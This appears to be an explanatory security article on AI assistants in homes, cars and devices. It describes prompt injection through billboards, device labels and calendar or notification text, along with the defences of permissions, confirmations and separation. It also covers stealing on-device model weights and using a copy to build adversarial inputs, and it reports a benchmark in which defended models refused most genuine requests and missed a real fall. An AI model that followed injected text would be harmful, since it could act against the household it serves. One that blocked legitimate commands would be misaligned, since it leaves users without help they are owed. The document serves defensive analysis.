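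Ignoring all visible text would not solve the problem, because a driving model needs to follow real road signs. In one example from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model was instructed to go straight but followed text on a billboard and turned right. In another, the same unprotected model drove past a "Road Closed" sign. An added check classified the billboard as irrelevant and stopped the car at the closed road. Both examples used edited street photographs, so they don't show how often the check would work in traffic.

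In all these tests, a working device passes on text that somebody else wrote. Few tests involve a hijacked device that writes the malicious text itself. *What's on My Network?* (2025) comes close by giving a language model false names and labels for household devices. A Ring doorbell was labeled as a smart plug, but the model still identified it from its other data. Because a false label isn't an instruction, the test doesn't show whether an attacker could use a device name to take control of an assistant.

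Who wrote the text doesn't affect how the model processes it, but it matters to the defender, because a hijacked camera could insert words into its images that nobody standing in front of the camera would see.

### Permissions, confirmation and separation

Limiting what an assistant can do works even when an attacker has manipulated the model. In November 2024, Gemini couldn't perform some actions on locks, gates, cameras and garage doors, and sent the user to a separate app instead, according to Google's rules quoted in Willison (2024). It could still control lights, heating and window coverings. The invitation attack opened windows, which could let a burglar in, so anyone listing dangerous devices has to consider what each one makes possible.

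Asking the user to confirm an action is less restrictive, but it protects only people who understand what they are approving. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reports that in the notification attack, Gemini's safeguards authorised actions the user had never knowingly approved. A confirmation should therefore state the actual action, such as "open the bedroom window", in words the outside text can't change. Confirmations should also be rare enough that people read them.

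Separation prevents outside text from determining which action the assistant takes. Nassi and colleagues propose that an assistant should not start other agents after reading outside material unless the user confirms. They also suggest working out the response with and without that material, and consulting the user when the results differ.

Outside data should sometimes affect what an assistant does. For example, someone who wants the heating on an hour before the first meeting needs the assistant to use the calendar. A conventional program could extract only the meeting's start time and pass that to the heating. A time of day cannot contain an instruction, although a false invitation could still turn the heating on at four in the morning. This approach works well for routines that a developer can foresee, but much less well for an assistant meant to handle any request.

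A defence can also make an assistant useless. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 17 short recordings from a home, including television speech and overheard conversation. Only three recordings called for action, and one of those showed a person who had really fallen. The models rarely acted when they shouldn't have, but every configuration missed the fall, and only one carried out any of the genuine requests. A program that never did anything would have been 82% accurate. With so few recordings the percentages mean little, but a test of a defence has to include genuine commands as well as attacks.

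### Copying a model from a phone, car or camera

Many devices run a model locally, which is fast, works without a connection and keeps private data on the device. It also gives the owner a copy of the weights. Someone with a phone app can search its files for the model. A car or camera may be harder to open, but its owner has unlimited time and can examine its storage or the updates its maker sends. An intruder who remotely gains full control of the device can do much the same.

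The large studies cover phones. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) analysed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app stores and found that 41% of those containing models didn't protect them. The team could still extract 66% of the protected models, according to a summary in *NeuroDeX* (2025). If both percentages refer to comparable groups, roughly 80% of the models could be copied.

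*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews a newer study in which researchers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Searching the app files succeeded for 49% of all models, or 34% when they counted identical models only once. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, so they don't show that protection has improved.

Such models are usually small. The camera that would need more than nine days to send a terabyte could send a 50-megabyte model in 40 seconds. The largest models run on servers, and nobody can extract their weights from a phone that only sends them questions. In federated learning, an attacker who joins receives the shared model without having to steal it.

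### What encryption and protected hardware add

Encrypting the stored model protects it from people who only have the file. But the device must decrypt the model to run it, and someone with full control of the device can then copy it from memory. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) points out that downloading the model afresh each time has the same weakness. The paper's own target was a Google service that checks images on Android phones, and the researchers recovered its model from stored files without needing to copy it from memory.

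An attacker may be able to use an app's model without breaking its encryption. A research tool called DeMistify finds the part of an app that runs the model and uses that part for the attacker's purposes. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, the tool succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

Protected hardware is a stronger barrier. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose memory even the device's operating system can't read. If the model is decrypted and run only there, an attacker needs more than control of the operating system to copy it. But the isolated part is often too small or slow for a whole model, so designers run most of the calculation on a faster, unprotected chip and disguise the weights they send to it.

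Suppose two weights are 2 and 3, and the protected part multiplies both by a secret number, 7. The fast chip receives 14 and 21. For inputs of 1 and 2, it calculates 14 × 1 + 21 × 2 = 56, and the protected part divides this by 7 to get the right answer, 8. An attacker who reads the fast chip's memory can tell that the second weight is 1.5 times the first, but not what either weight is. Real schemes hide the weights better, but they can also leave patterns. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that uses such a pattern to break one of these schemes, ArrowCloak.

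Even if the hardware is perfectly secure, an attacker can send the model thousands of inputs, record the outputs and train an imitation on them. This takes more work than copying the model file, and the imitation may be less exact.

### How a copy helps an attacker prepare

An attacker with a copy of the model can test false inputs privately, without triggering an alarm or reaching a limit on the number of attempts. The attacker can also use the copy to find which small changes to an input will have the most effect.

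A security camera's model might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, add up the results and raise an alarm if the total is high enough. To avoid being noticed, an attacker can change each pixel by only 0.01. Without the weights, the attacker has to guess whether to make each pixel lighter or darker, so most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.05. With the weights, the attacker can make every change lower the total, which then falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, a hundred times as much. Real models are more complicated, but attackers can use the same principle against them.

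*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes a method that recovered 18 common models with a reported accuracy of 99%. Attacks prepared with the recovered models reduced the targets' accuracy by 88.65% on average. Sun and colleagues warn that stolen models can help attackers get past logins that rely on a model, such as face recognition.

When a maker installs the same model in every camera, an input that fools an attacker's copy of that model should fool all the cameras, if the attacker can reproduce it in front of the lens. The maker can't take the copy back, but it can send out a retrained model. Some of the attacker's inputs may work on the new model too, and cameras that never receive the update will keep running the old one.
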